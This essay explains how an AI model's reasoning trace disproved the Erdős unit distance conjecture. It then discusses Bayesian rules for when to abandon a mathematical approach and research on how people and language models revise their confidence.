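A counting argument then replaces the assumption. With *t* primes there are 2^(*td*) combinations of factors. If the ideals fall into at most *H*ᵈ classes, some class must contain at least (2ᵗ/*H*)ᵈ of them. If *H* is 100, for example, seven primes give 2⁷ = 128, so at least 1.28ᵈ combinations share a class, and the number of usable steps still grows exponentially with *d*.

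The construction also needs infinitely many suitable fields. In 1964 Golod and Shafarevich proved that there are infinite towers of fields in which *H* can stay fixed as the degree rises, and later work showed how to make chosen primes split in every field of such a tower. At first the model could not get enough primes for the size of *H*. If it chose the primes first and then looked for a field in which they split, *H* grew faster than 2ᵗ.

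The model solved this by choosing the field first. If it starts with a field built from *r* small primes, it can split a number of further primes proportional to *r*², while log *H* grows only like *r* log *r*. For large enough *r*, the choices therefore outnumber the classes. The primes that split may be very large, which makes δ tiny, but any positive δ refutes the conjecture.

The mathematicians who checked the proof simplified it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, they use a single prime, 101, and repeated powers of its factors. Sawin had this idea after reading the model's proof. Their δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin later obtained 0.014 by refining every step.

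### Why experts had left this path

Sawin also explains in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* why an expert might have considered other number fields and stopped. The natural generalisation of Erdős's grid picks another CM field, keeps it fixed and lets the number of points grow. It is then best to use every suitable prime factor below some limit *X*. For every field, there are about *X*/(2 log *X*) of these factors and the size of the point set depends on *X* in the same way, so the result is exactly Erdős's bound. Fields differ only in smaller terms that fluctuate, so each field does slightly better for some values of *X* and slightly worse for others. The calculation gives no reason to expect that a sequence of fields would help.

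The model made nearly the same calculation as Sawin. On page 28 it used the smallest primes in a field of degree *d* and found that the degree cancelled, leaving the Erdős scale. The "dangerous thought" about a single fixed prime comes right after this. Sawin's calculation is correct for a fixed field, but it does not cover fields whose degree grows while the primes stay the same.

Small examples would have been discouraging too. Understanding AI describes a pattern of 1,345 points, built similarly to the new construction, with 5,916 unit distances. A square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. If we compare only the exponents, Sawin's construction doesn't overtake Erdős's grid until the number of points *n* has roughly 10²¹ digits, so no computer experiment could have shown that the approach was winning.

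Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, had looked for a counterexample. Following a suggestion from Boris Alexeev, he considered a varying family of fields whose degree stayed bounded, and made no progress. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but he describes that as "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out. Anyone who tries it has to choose the size of the primes, the size of the region and how much splitting to require, with little intuition to go on. Tsimerman dropped the approach because of the time and effort it would probably take, without having shown that it would fail. Scientific American likewise judged that even the few people looking for a counterexample would have been unlikely to follow such a tedious path without some hint of success.

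Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists four unlikely conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet. They would have had to spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős repeatedly said was true, and believe that other number fields were worth exploring at length. They would also have had to know enough class field theory, the branch of number theory that supplies the towers, to see that existing results could finish the argument.

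Only the last condition is about knowledge, while the other three depend on how people choose to spend their time. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the mathematicians who examined the proof, believes that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one a month earlier. She made that judgement already knowing the answer, but it fits Bloom's account that the necessary mathematics existed and few people had a reason to combine it for this problem.

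### Shankar's reading and the success rate

Arul Shankar, a number theorist who read the trace, was struck that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample, although experts widely believed the conjecture. He suggests some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition towards constructions. Any of the three would produce the same emphasis. A model with only the predisposition would have appeared to have good intuition on this problem, because the conjecture was false, but would have wasted its time on a true one.

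Shankar also says that the model went through ideas quickly until it reached the passage beginning "Suppose optimistically that", and then worked methodically towards the proof. That passage is a turning point, since CM fields and a fixed set of primes remain the main subject from there on. But the central idea had already appeared on pages 8 and 28, and the later pages also contain false starts. The model first tries a type of tower that doesn't always produce CM fields, takes the primes and the field in the wrong order, and goes back to finite fields once more.

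After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's chart shows the internal model solving it in about half of its runs at the largest token budget. At that rate, five independent runs would include at least one success about 97% of the time. The proof was therefore not a rare accident for a model with that budget, although a single successful run could still contain dozens of failed approaches. OpenAI already knew its model could solve this problem when it ran the test, so the rate can't be applied to the other Erdős problems the company had tried.

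Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, could also disprove the conjecture when given a small hint. By then Ma knew which direction worked, which nobody had known before the proof. Still, the result suggests that a weaker model could carry out much of the technical argument once someone had pointed it in that direction.

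## How far failed attempts should lower confidence in an approach

Tsimerman set aside number fields of growing degree, and the model rejected CM fields twice before it succeeded with them. It is fairer to judge these decisions by whether the searcher's confidence fitted the evidence available at the time than by hindsight now that the proof exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) writes in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* that anyone pursuing a line of attack has to keep asking whether and when to abandon it. Probability theory gives an exact answer in simple cases.

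### The updating rule

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the searcher's starting credence that an approach is sound, meaning that it can lead to a proof, and let *h* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds if it is. If the approach is unsound, every attempt fails. A run of *t* failures therefore has probability (1 − *h*)ᵗ if the approach is sound and 1 if it isn't. By Bayes's theorem, the credence after *t* failures is

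```
p(1 − h)^t / [p(1 − h)^t + 1 − p]
```

With *p* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.2, one failure lowers the credence to 0.26 and five lower it to 0.12. Five failures don't rule the approach out, because a sound approach would fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

The chance that the next attempt works, which starts at 0.06, is the credence multiplied by *h*. Suppose a rival approach has a starting credence of 0.1 but an *h* of 0.3, so a first attempt at it has a 0.03 chance of working. After four failures, the first approach's chance has dropped to 0.0299, just below the rival's. The searcher should then switch, even though the first approach is still more likely to be sound, at 0.15 against 0.10.

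If the first attempt at the rival fails, its chance drops to 0.022, and the original approach is ahead again. The best order starts with four attempts at the original, one at the rival, two more at the original and another at the rival. A perfectly rational searcher would switch back and forth like this even without any new ideas, and a reader of its reasoning trace could easily mistake this for indecision.

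### The price of another attempt

If there is no rival approach, the searcher has to decide when to give up. Suppose a solution is worth 1 and each attempt takes effort worth 0.02. Another attempt is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 0.02. After six failures the chance is 0.0202, so a seventh attempt is just worth making, but if that fails too, the chance drops to 0.016 and the searcher should stop.

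If the penalty for each attempt is 0.0002 instead, a searcher following the same rule stops after 28 failures. By the last attempt, its credence in the approach is about one in a thousand. With the same beliefs and evidence, it continues past seven failures only because the penalty is smaller. So a fast machine's persistence with an unlikely approach doesn't by itself show that it judges badly.

The searcher that uses fewer resources per attempt is also less likely to abandon a sound approach. It stops after 28 failures and so abandons a sound approach about 0.2% of the time, compared with 21% for the searcher that stops after seven. But a hundredfold reduction in resources per attempt only quadruples the number of attempts worth making, because each failure reduces by a fifth the chance that a sound approach would have failed every time so far. Each further tenfold reduction justifies only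 about ten more attempts.

When an attempt takes a lot of work, a searcher needs high confidence to make even one. Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, and the philosopher David Corfield (2001), in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, thinks he would hardly have done so without great faith that it was true. The French Academy of Sciences, by contrast, refused to examine the many solutions to squaring the circle that amateurs sent in, even before anyone had proved the task impossible. Corfield reconstructs the decision as multiplying the small probability that the circle could be squared at all by the small probability that an unknown author had managed it. With so small a chance of success, even the modest effort of reading a manuscript was enough to justify pruning by judgement.

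### When failures are not alike

The rule assumes that attempts are independent, that the searcher knows *h*, and that approaches have nothing in common. Real searches break all three assumptions, and the effects go in different directions.

If five attempts fail because of the same misreading, they amount to one failure, and the credence should be 0.26 instead of 0.12.

Suppose a searcher doesn't know *h*, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the approach is sound, but thinks it equally likely to be 0.35 or 0.05, which averages 0.2. After ten failures, the searcher's credence that the approach is sound is 0.12, compared with 0.04 for one who knew that *h* was 0.2, because the failures might mean only that the approach is hard. Yet the next attempt is less likely to work, with a chance of 0.0066 instead of 0.0088, because if the approach is sound, *h* is almost certainly 0.05. A searcher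 can therefore have good reason to stop working on an approach that may still be sound.

A failure can even raise confidence. Suppose an attempt falls short but proves an important special case, and that this happens 30% of the time when an approach is sound and 10% when it isn't. Then the failure raises a credence of 0.3 to 0.56. Corfield describes something similar in Henri Poincaré's work on the duality theorem, a result in topology. Poincaré found that the proof relied on a false assumption about how certain shapes intersect, but still believed that the general strategy could work if the intersections were better controlled. Corfield can only guess how this affected Poincaré's confidence in the theorem, but thinks that coming so close quite probably gave him hope for another version. By contrast, a failure that reveals a contradiction in the approach lowers the credence to zero.

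When two approaches depend on the same lemma, evidence about one should change confidence in the other. Suppose both need a lemma that has a 0.5 chance of being true. If it is true, the first approach is sound with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, so confidence starts at 0.3 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Five failures on the first, with *h* at 0.2 as before, lower confidence in the second from 0.2 to 0.15, although nobody has tried it. If one of those attempts had proved the lemma before failing, confidence in the second would have risen to 0.4. The stored lemmas in AlphaProof Nexus let one sketch benefit from another's failure in this way.

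Trying to prove a conjecture and trying to disprove it are the most closely linked approaches, since evidence against one is evidence for the other. Suppose a searcher is 90% sure that a conjecture is true. If it is true, each attempt at a proof has a 0.05 chance of working. If it is false, each attempt at a counterexample has a 0.3 chance. At first a proof is the better bet, with an overall chance of 0.045 against 0.03 for a counterexample. After eight failed proofs, a counterexample is slightly better, although the searcher is still 86% sure that the conjecture is true. Believing the unit distance conjecture was therefore not enough reason to avoid looking for a counterexample. The difficulty of each search also mattered, and the search for a counterexample looked long and unpromising.

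People can be slow to switch from trying to prove a conjecture to trying to disprove it. *Guessing the Truth* (2010) tells how the topologist Erik Zeeman spent almost ten years trying to prove a conjecture about knots, then one day tried to disprove it and succeeded within hours. The story is memorable partly because the switch worked, so it is weak evidence of how often switching helps.

Gowers notes that for some problems, searching for a proof and searching for a counterexample are almost the same activity, because a good way to find a proof is to look for a counterexample and examine why none works. Early in his career, he spent a long time trying to prove a statement about Banach spaces (a kind of infinite-dimensional space) that turned out to be false, but some of the ideas later helped him solve other problems. A stopping rule that counts only the original goal would undervalue those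 attempts.

### Pólya's patterns

The updating rule needs a starting credence but doesn't provide one. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya used his own research to study where such judgements come from. *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* quotes the pattern he called fundamental: if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible.

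How much more depends on how likely B would have been without A. Gowers derives this from Bayes's theorem:

```
P(A given B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B given not-A) × P(not-A)]
```

Suppose A implies B, and A starts with a 50% chance of being true. If B had only a 5% chance of being true if A were false, finding that B is true raises the probability of A to 95%. If B had a 90% chance of being true even if A were false, the probability of A rises only to 53%. For example, Goldbach's conjecture implies that 10,000,000 is the sum of two primes. Primes are common enough that this would almost certainly be true even if the conjecture were false, so checking it provides almost no support.

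The number of successes or failures is a poor guide to how much they should change confidence in an idea. In an example from Corfield, the mathematician John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient in a series from the theory of elliptic curves, is one more than 196,883, a number associated with a huge symmetry group called the monster. The two subjects seemed unrelated, and people told McKay that the idea was nonsense. But the next coefficient, 21,493,760, was also a simple sum of the monster's numbers, and so was the one after it. Three or four such matches made a connection nearly certain, whereas Corfield notes that another 100 million confirmations of the Riemann hypothesis would have changed few minds.

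Pólya also listed signs that should raise confidence in a plan. In Corfield's summary, these include that the plan uses all the relevant information, that a similar plan has solved an analogous problem, and that the plan itself has already solved a special case. The construction that disproved the unit distance conjecture would have had mixed support from these signs beforehand. It generalised Erdős's grid, then the best arrangement known, but no example small enough to compute would have beaten the grid.

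The searcher has to apply the patterns to everything it has learned. Corfield illustrates an objection by the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the example of a number that might be divisible by 4. Being even is a consequence of being divisible by 4, so learning that the number is even should make divisibility by 4 more likely. But learning that the number is either 2 or 6 shows that it is even and also rules out divisibility by 4. Similarly, an argument that proves one lemma an approach needs can also show that the next lemma is false.

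Pólya thought that such patterns determine whether a credence should rise or fall but not by how much, which can differ between two equally expert mathematicians. The physicist Edwin Jaynes wanted to make the patterns quantitative and showed that one of Pólya's main arguments against doing so contained a miscalculation. But even Jaynes saw little hope of putting useful numbers on the rival theories that working scientists face. Figures such as 0.3 and 0.2 are best taken as illustrations. The conclusion that more attempts are justified when each one takes less effort doesn't depend on the exact figures.

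### A reasoner who already knows every theorem

Standard Bayesian theory does not allow a credence of 0.3 in a mathematical approach. It gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and makes any consequence of a statement at least as probable as the statement, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. Whether an approach contains a proof of a given length is a consequence of the axioms, however long it takes to find out. A perfect Bayesian who was certain of the axioms would therefore give the approach a credence of 0 or 1 before trying it, and further thinking could not change that credence.

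In 2023 Gowers was willing to give the Riemann hypothesis at least a 90% chance of being true. A logically omniscient reasoner who accepted the axioms would have had no such doubt and would have learned nothing from a proof.

Corfield argues that logical omniscience can't be the standard for a rational person. Suppose someone can bet that a far-off digit of π, which nobody has calculated, is 9, or bet at the same odds that it isn't. The second bet is clearly better. But if the digit happens to be 9, that fact follows from the formulas for π, so logical omniscience requires the bettor to prefer the first.

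One defence of omniscience is that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone who offers different odds on two logically equivalent statements. Corfield replies that the bookmaker has to know the statements are equivalent, and that people also lose money when they bet on physics or elections against someone better informed. The loss shows that they lacked information, not that they were irrational.

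A mathematical statement is already either true or false, so it is unclear what it means to give it a probability. Gowers defines a number by taking five digits of 2¹²⁰⁰, starting with the 201st, and adding the number they form to 1,000,000. Before calculating it, he gives it a 7% chance of being prime, because about 7% of the numbers in that range are. The number is 1,006,441, which is prime. The 7% was the share of primes among numbers chosen in similarly arbitrary ways. A credence of 0.3 in an approach could likewise mean that about 30% of similar-looking approaches work, although it is much harder to say which approaches are alike.

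Several people have tried to relax the theory so that thinking can change a credence. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through calculation, without any new observation. His main example was chess, where the rules already determine whether a position is winning, but a player's probability that it is winning changes with each line they analyse. On this view, a failed attempt at a proof is ordinary evidence, because it gives the searcher a new result.

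The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker set of rules in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). As Corfield describes them, the rules let a person give some probability to any statement they don't know to be false. Hacking meant "know" strictly, so someone can know that *p* is true and that *p* implies *q*, yet not know *q*, "simply because he has not thought of putting them together".

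Taken alone, this would excuse someone who bets on the answer to a sum without working it out, even with a calculator within reach. Hacking's answer is that reasoning is an action like any other, and people should do it when the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes. The stopping rule follows the same principle. Logical omniscience requires unlimited reasoning and doesn't help anyone choose which calculation to do next.

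### A market in mathematical statements

Hacking's rules permit uncertainty about mathematics but give little guidance on how it should change over time. *Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and keeps revising those probabilities. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain the algorithm as a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's credence in the statement, so a credence of 0.5 means that the reasoner will buy or sell a share for 50 cents.

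Meanwhile, a separate process proves more and more statements. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader who risks a limited amount and uses an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices. ("Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

Suppose a slow program prints one number a day, and the number is always even. If a logical inductor kept pricing "tomorrow's number is even" at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents each time, with no limit on the total profit. The price must therefore approach $1, and it can do so for numbers far ahead of any the program has printed. The inductor can thus become confident in a statement before it has a proof. When the answers look random, as the digits of π do, the prices settle at the observed frequencies.

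Logical induction values a trader's shares by what they would be worth in every imaginable world that doesn't contradict what has been proved so far. If the process has proved that P and Q can't both be true, one share in each is worth at most $1 in total. A statement that nobody can ever prove or disprove can still have a price between $0 and $1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a simpler market paid only when someone proved a statement, its prices would measure provability rather than truth.

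Logical induction shows that a reasoner can be uncertain about mathematics without being open to endless exploitation. But its guarantees concern the long run, so a reasoner can have any credence after five failures and still meet the criterion. The searcher still has to estimate *p* and *h* for a single approach.

### No predictable drift

We can check how a credence changes even if nobody can say what it should be. In the earlier example, where *p* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.2, the next attempt has a 6% chance of working, which would raise the credence to 1, and a 94% chance of failing, which would lower it to about 0.255. The average of these two credences, weighted by their chances, is 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.255 = 0.3, the same as the current credence.

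A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. A searcher's credence can meet this condition even if the searcher knows it will probably fall, but not if the searcher expects it to change on average. If a mathematician's credence is 0.3 today and its expected value after another week's work is 0.2, the mathematician already has a reason to lower it to 0.2.

A reasoner doesn't need logical omniscience to avoid predictable drift in its confidence. If a logical inductor's prices, which represent its probabilities, kept drifting downwards in a predictable way, a trader could sell shares and buy them back later for less. In the long run, no efficient trader can keep making a profit this way.

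The condition also limits how much a credence should swing. For a martingale, the expected sum of the squared changes equals the expected square of the final credence minus *p*². Since a credence is never more than 1, its square is never more than the credence itself, whose expected value is *p*. The expected sum is therefore at most *p* − *p*², which is never more than 0.25. A single move from 0.1 to 0.9 contributes 0.64. A rational searcher may occasionally make such a move, but a searcher who does so regularly is overreacting to the evidence.

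A fair test of whether real searchers' credences drift must use the credences for a whole set of approaches, chosen before anyone knows which of them will work. Even a perfect searcher's credence falls on average for approaches that eventually fail and rises for those that succeed. The potential that Bachmann and colleagues measured also rises along correct traces.

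## How people and models revise their judgement of an approach

Bayes's theorem specifies how much a failed attempt should lower confidence in an approach. The psychologist Ward Edwards used poker chips to measure how much people's confidence changes with evidence. In a typical version from the 1960s, one bag contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another contains the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. People typically put the chance that the bag is the mostly red one at between 0.7 and 0.8. The right answer is 0.97, because there are four more red chips than blue, and each extra red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3.

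Edwards concluded that people update too little, but later experiments found that they also overreact, for instance when a vivid description makes them ignore how common something is. In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed that people pay attention to how striking the evidence is and neglect how much of it there is. If that holds for mathematics, someone searching for a proof would be slow to lose confidence over a long run of unremarkable failures and might make too much of one dramatic setback. The pattern may not carry over, though, because judging a proof strategy is very different from estimating the contents of a bag.

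### Students, mathematicians and chess players

In *Learning to think mathematically*, the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld describes more than a hundred videotapes of high-school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and never reconsidered it. One pair kept to their approach for the full 20 minutes despite clear signs that it wasn't working, and afterwards couldn't explain how it would have helped.

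Schoenfeld contrasts the students with a mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem. The mathematician spent more than half the time trying to understand the problem and regularly commented on progress, at one point admitting to not knowing where to start. Most of the students could more readily recall the relevant facts. The mathematician also had plenty of bad ideas, but dropped them early and solved the problem, which few of the students did. This is only one person's session, though Schoenfeld considers it fairly typical of experts. He later recalled that other research from the 1970s and early 1980s found the same difference between effective and unsuccessful problem solvers.

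Students can learn to reconsider their approach. In Schoenfeld's problem-solving course, they worked in small groups while the instructor asked what they were doing, why, and how it would help. At first they had no answers, and it took most of a semester before they routinely discussed these questions among themselves. After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts stuck with the first plan regardless of how it was going. One pair dropped an unjustified assumption after a few minutes, spent eight and a half minutes on complicated calculations, decided that those weren't helping either, and soon found a solution. The course had other aims too, so the questions may not explain the whole change.

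Students who stick with one approach for too long may still give up on the problem too soon. When Schoenfeld asked pupils in twelve high-school classes how long they should work on a problem before they know it's impossible, their average answer was 11.7 minutes.

Experts can also get stuck on an idea that works. Psychologists use the term *Einstellung* for the way a familiar solution can block a better one. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players a position with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar win said they were looking for a better one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered to the first solution. When the researchers altered the position so that the familiar win no longer worked, players of the same standard could find the shorter one.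 The effect was smaller in stronger players, so expertise alone doesn't explain it.

### The feeling of getting closer

People often judge an approach by whether it seems to be bringing them closer to the answer. To measure that feeling, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, had students mark a line between "cold" and "hot" every 15 seconds as they worked. Some of the problems were school algebra. Others were brainteasers that depend on one insight, such as how to plant four trees so that each is the same distance from all the others. (One of them goes on a hill.)

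In algebra, the ratings rose gradually during the last minute before a correct answer, but on the brainteasers they hardly rose until people had the answer. Metcalfe had found earlier that ratings climbed more steadily when the answer was wrong than when it was right. In 78% of the brainteasers and anagrams that people solved correctly, their rating rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before they had the answer.

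Metcalfe and Wiebe also asked students to rank five problems of each type by how likely they thought they were to solve them. On average, the results were equivalent to ranking a problem the student went on to solve above one the student failed about 70% of the time in algebra and 54% of the time for brainteasers, which is barely better than guessing. Ranking the problems by how many students solved them would have been more accurate, at about 80% in algebra and almost 90% for brainteasers. The students were also overconfident, especially about the brainteasers, where they expected to solve 59% but solved 34%.

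The contrast between gradual and sudden progress is less well supported. Metcalfe and Wiebe had no clear rule for deciding which problems needed an insight, and they proposed defining insight by the sudden jump in warmth ratings, which would make their main result true by definition. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), 51 people tried to work out how 32 magic tricks were done and reported whether each solution came as an insight. Their insights were more often correct than their other solutions, but the warmth ratings before the two kinds of solution did not differ.

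All these problems took minutes. A mathematician who spends months on an approach gets partial results along the way, which might make the feeling of progress more reliable, or might strengthen it without making it more reliable.

### Reading a forecast from hidden states

Researchers can look for something like a warmth rating in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the answer will be right. This requires access to the hidden states, so the studies here used open-weight models, most of them far smaller than those that produced this year's proofs.

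Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided reasoning traces wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new line of thought. Each passage contained a provisional answer, and they used a probe to predict from the hidden state at the end of the passage whether that answer was correct. Most of the probes scored above 0.7 on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The best, for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, scored above 0.9.

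The hidden states contained part of this information before the model had written its answer. In one model, the probe was right 79% of the time at the end of a passage and about two-thirds of the time a tenth of the way through. Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to stop the model once a provisional answer looked right. This saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy, which shows that the model had been continuing even when its hidden states held good evidence that it could stop.

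A model may also continue with an approach despite early signs that it will fail. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe on a small model could predict failure from the first step alone with an AUROC of 0.787, almost as well as from the complete trace. The model still wrote several more incorrect steps. That figure comes from only 89 examples, however, and such an early signal might show only that the question is hard.

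*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for that explanation. It examined models that pass their data through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across different questions once the comparison took difficulty into account, but they still helped distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one to the same question. That ability is more useful for pruning, because a searcher has to choose between approaches to one problem.

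A searcher also needs to recognise when a branch has become a dead end. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. They restarted wrong traces from many different points and counted how often the model recovered, much as Bachmann and colleagues did to measure the potential. Some problems were practically hopeless from the start. On others, the model could recover from any point in the trace. The remaining traces had a fatal step, such as a sign error, after which the model almost never recovered.

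The main probe for the larger model gave the wrong answer at least a 50% chance of being right at the end of 81% of traces with a fatal step, compared with 47% of traces from which the model could still have recovered. The probe was therefore worse at detecting errors in the cases where going back would have mattered most. No single probe located the fatal step more accurately than a simple rule that guessed a late step from the length of the trace. At predicting whether the answer was right, the probe was slightly better than a program that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked (AUROC 0.81 versus 0.77).

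None of these results shows that a model uses the signal a probe finds. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, give an example of a model that does rely on an internal signal. They used DeepSeek-R1's training method to teach a model one arithmetic game, combining given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check each attempt in a very regular format. Switching off as few as three of its attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, stopped it from verifying its attempts. But checking whether a sum reaches its target is much simpler than judging whether an approach to a proof is promising.

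### Confidence that grows with the text

A model's earlier text affects what it writes next, so an early guess can influence the evidence that follows. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call one version of this idea hypothesis lock-in. The opening sentences commit the model to a hypothesis, later sentences tend to agree with it, and the model's stated confidence rises as they agree more, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

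Their experiment does little to support the idea. It used 47 trick questions, and only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered them at different reasoning lengths. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers, fell to 0.015 at the longest length, although the theory predicts an eventual rise. Hiremath and Hiremath also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. The two figures can't both be right, because the calibration error, as they define it, is never smaller than that difference.

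*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows this more clearly in models that answer questions about images. A model reasoned and answered, then did so again with all its earlier text still in view. After one such round, the probability it assigned to its answer rose almost to 1, but its accuracy did not improve. A person would make the same mistake if they reread their notes and treated each reading as new evidence.

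The martingale condition, that a rational reasoner's current belief should not predict the direction of the next change, lets researchers look for this kind of error without knowing the right answers. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had six models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum and whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line to predict each change in belief from the belief before it, and called the slope the Martingale Score. The score should be zero. A positive score means that higher beliefs tend to go up more, or down less, than lower ones.

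With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are for a single step, so the drift can accumulate over a long trace. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the six, had a positive score in all nine of its combinations. Telling the models to think critically lowered the overall average only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072.

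Good reasoning can also produce a positive score if the model's initial guesses are too cautious. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.7 to ten claims, nine of which are true, and 0.3 to another ten, nine of which are false. If good reasoning moves these credences to 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 1, even though the model has become more accurate. Forecasting results from He and colleagues suggest that initial caution isn't the main explanation for positive scores, since setups with scores further from zero tended to make worse predictions.

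None of the three subjects is mathematics, where a calculation can settle a question. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) comes closer to mathematics because it tested OLMO-3.1-32B on grade-school word problems, along with hard science questions. The paper tracked the model through a series of thoughts and answers and found a predictable drift that faded after the early steps. However, it measured the drift in a numerical representation of the reasoning, so the result doesn't show how the model's confidence in an approach changed.

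### Choosing the next experiment

A well-judged estimate is useful only if it improves the searcher's next choice. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested such choices in AI research with eight open-ended tasks in areas such as selecting training data for language models. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate agent writes the code, runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

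If an expert needs 40 hours of computation to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier counts only the computation that the experiments used, so the 120 hours were the only limit on a model's thinking time.

The best models were still worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people with the strongest runs first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also rarely abandoned an idea partway through, because it combined several training runs in one experiment, where people typically changed one thing at a time, and it usually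 cancelled only when the code had a bug.

Jaffe and Sherburn also made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It then often predicted scores in advance and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before, but the uncertainty range included no improvement.

Choosing experiments is like choosing an approach to a proof because in both cases the searcher has a limited budget, uncertain options and a chance to learn from each attempt. But a TasteVal experiment usually returns a score, so the researcher can improve a solution gradually. A half-finished proof has no score, and a proof with a single gap may be worthless. In a version closer to proof search, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method on four tasks. The multipliers of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, although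 with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

The kinds of success differ too. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The human submissions contained none either. Most of the better ones combined or adapted known methods. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture also relied on known theorems, but the searcher had to persist with an unusual combination of them for a long time without a score to show that it was working.

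Models do worse on tests that measure agreement with people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Fable 5 was right on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by models with the papers researchers later wrote. The models were worse at choosing concrete approaches than at finding the broad directions a field was taking. A low score on such tests can mean that a model's judgement is poor or just unusual. At the start of 2026, the approach that disproved the unit distance conjecture would probably have scored poorly on a test of agreement with experts.

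### People and models compared

People and models have expectations about an approach before they try it. Mathematicians get theirs from training, colleagues and past results. A reasoning model gets its expectations from the text it learned from, much of it written by mathematicians, and from the attempts that its later training rewarded. It doesn't necessarily share experts' preferences. One model spent most of the unit distance trace looking for a counterexample that most experts thought did not exist. People can report their expectations, though Metcalfe and Wiebe's students did this badly. A researcher can also estimate a model's expectations by running it many times and counting how often it starts with a given approach.

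A failed calculation or a successful special case gives both people and models evidence about whether an approach will work. People also respond to the opinions of others and to the feeling of getting closer to a proof. A model working alone has mainly its own text to use, and repeating a judgement there can raise its confidence without any new evidence.

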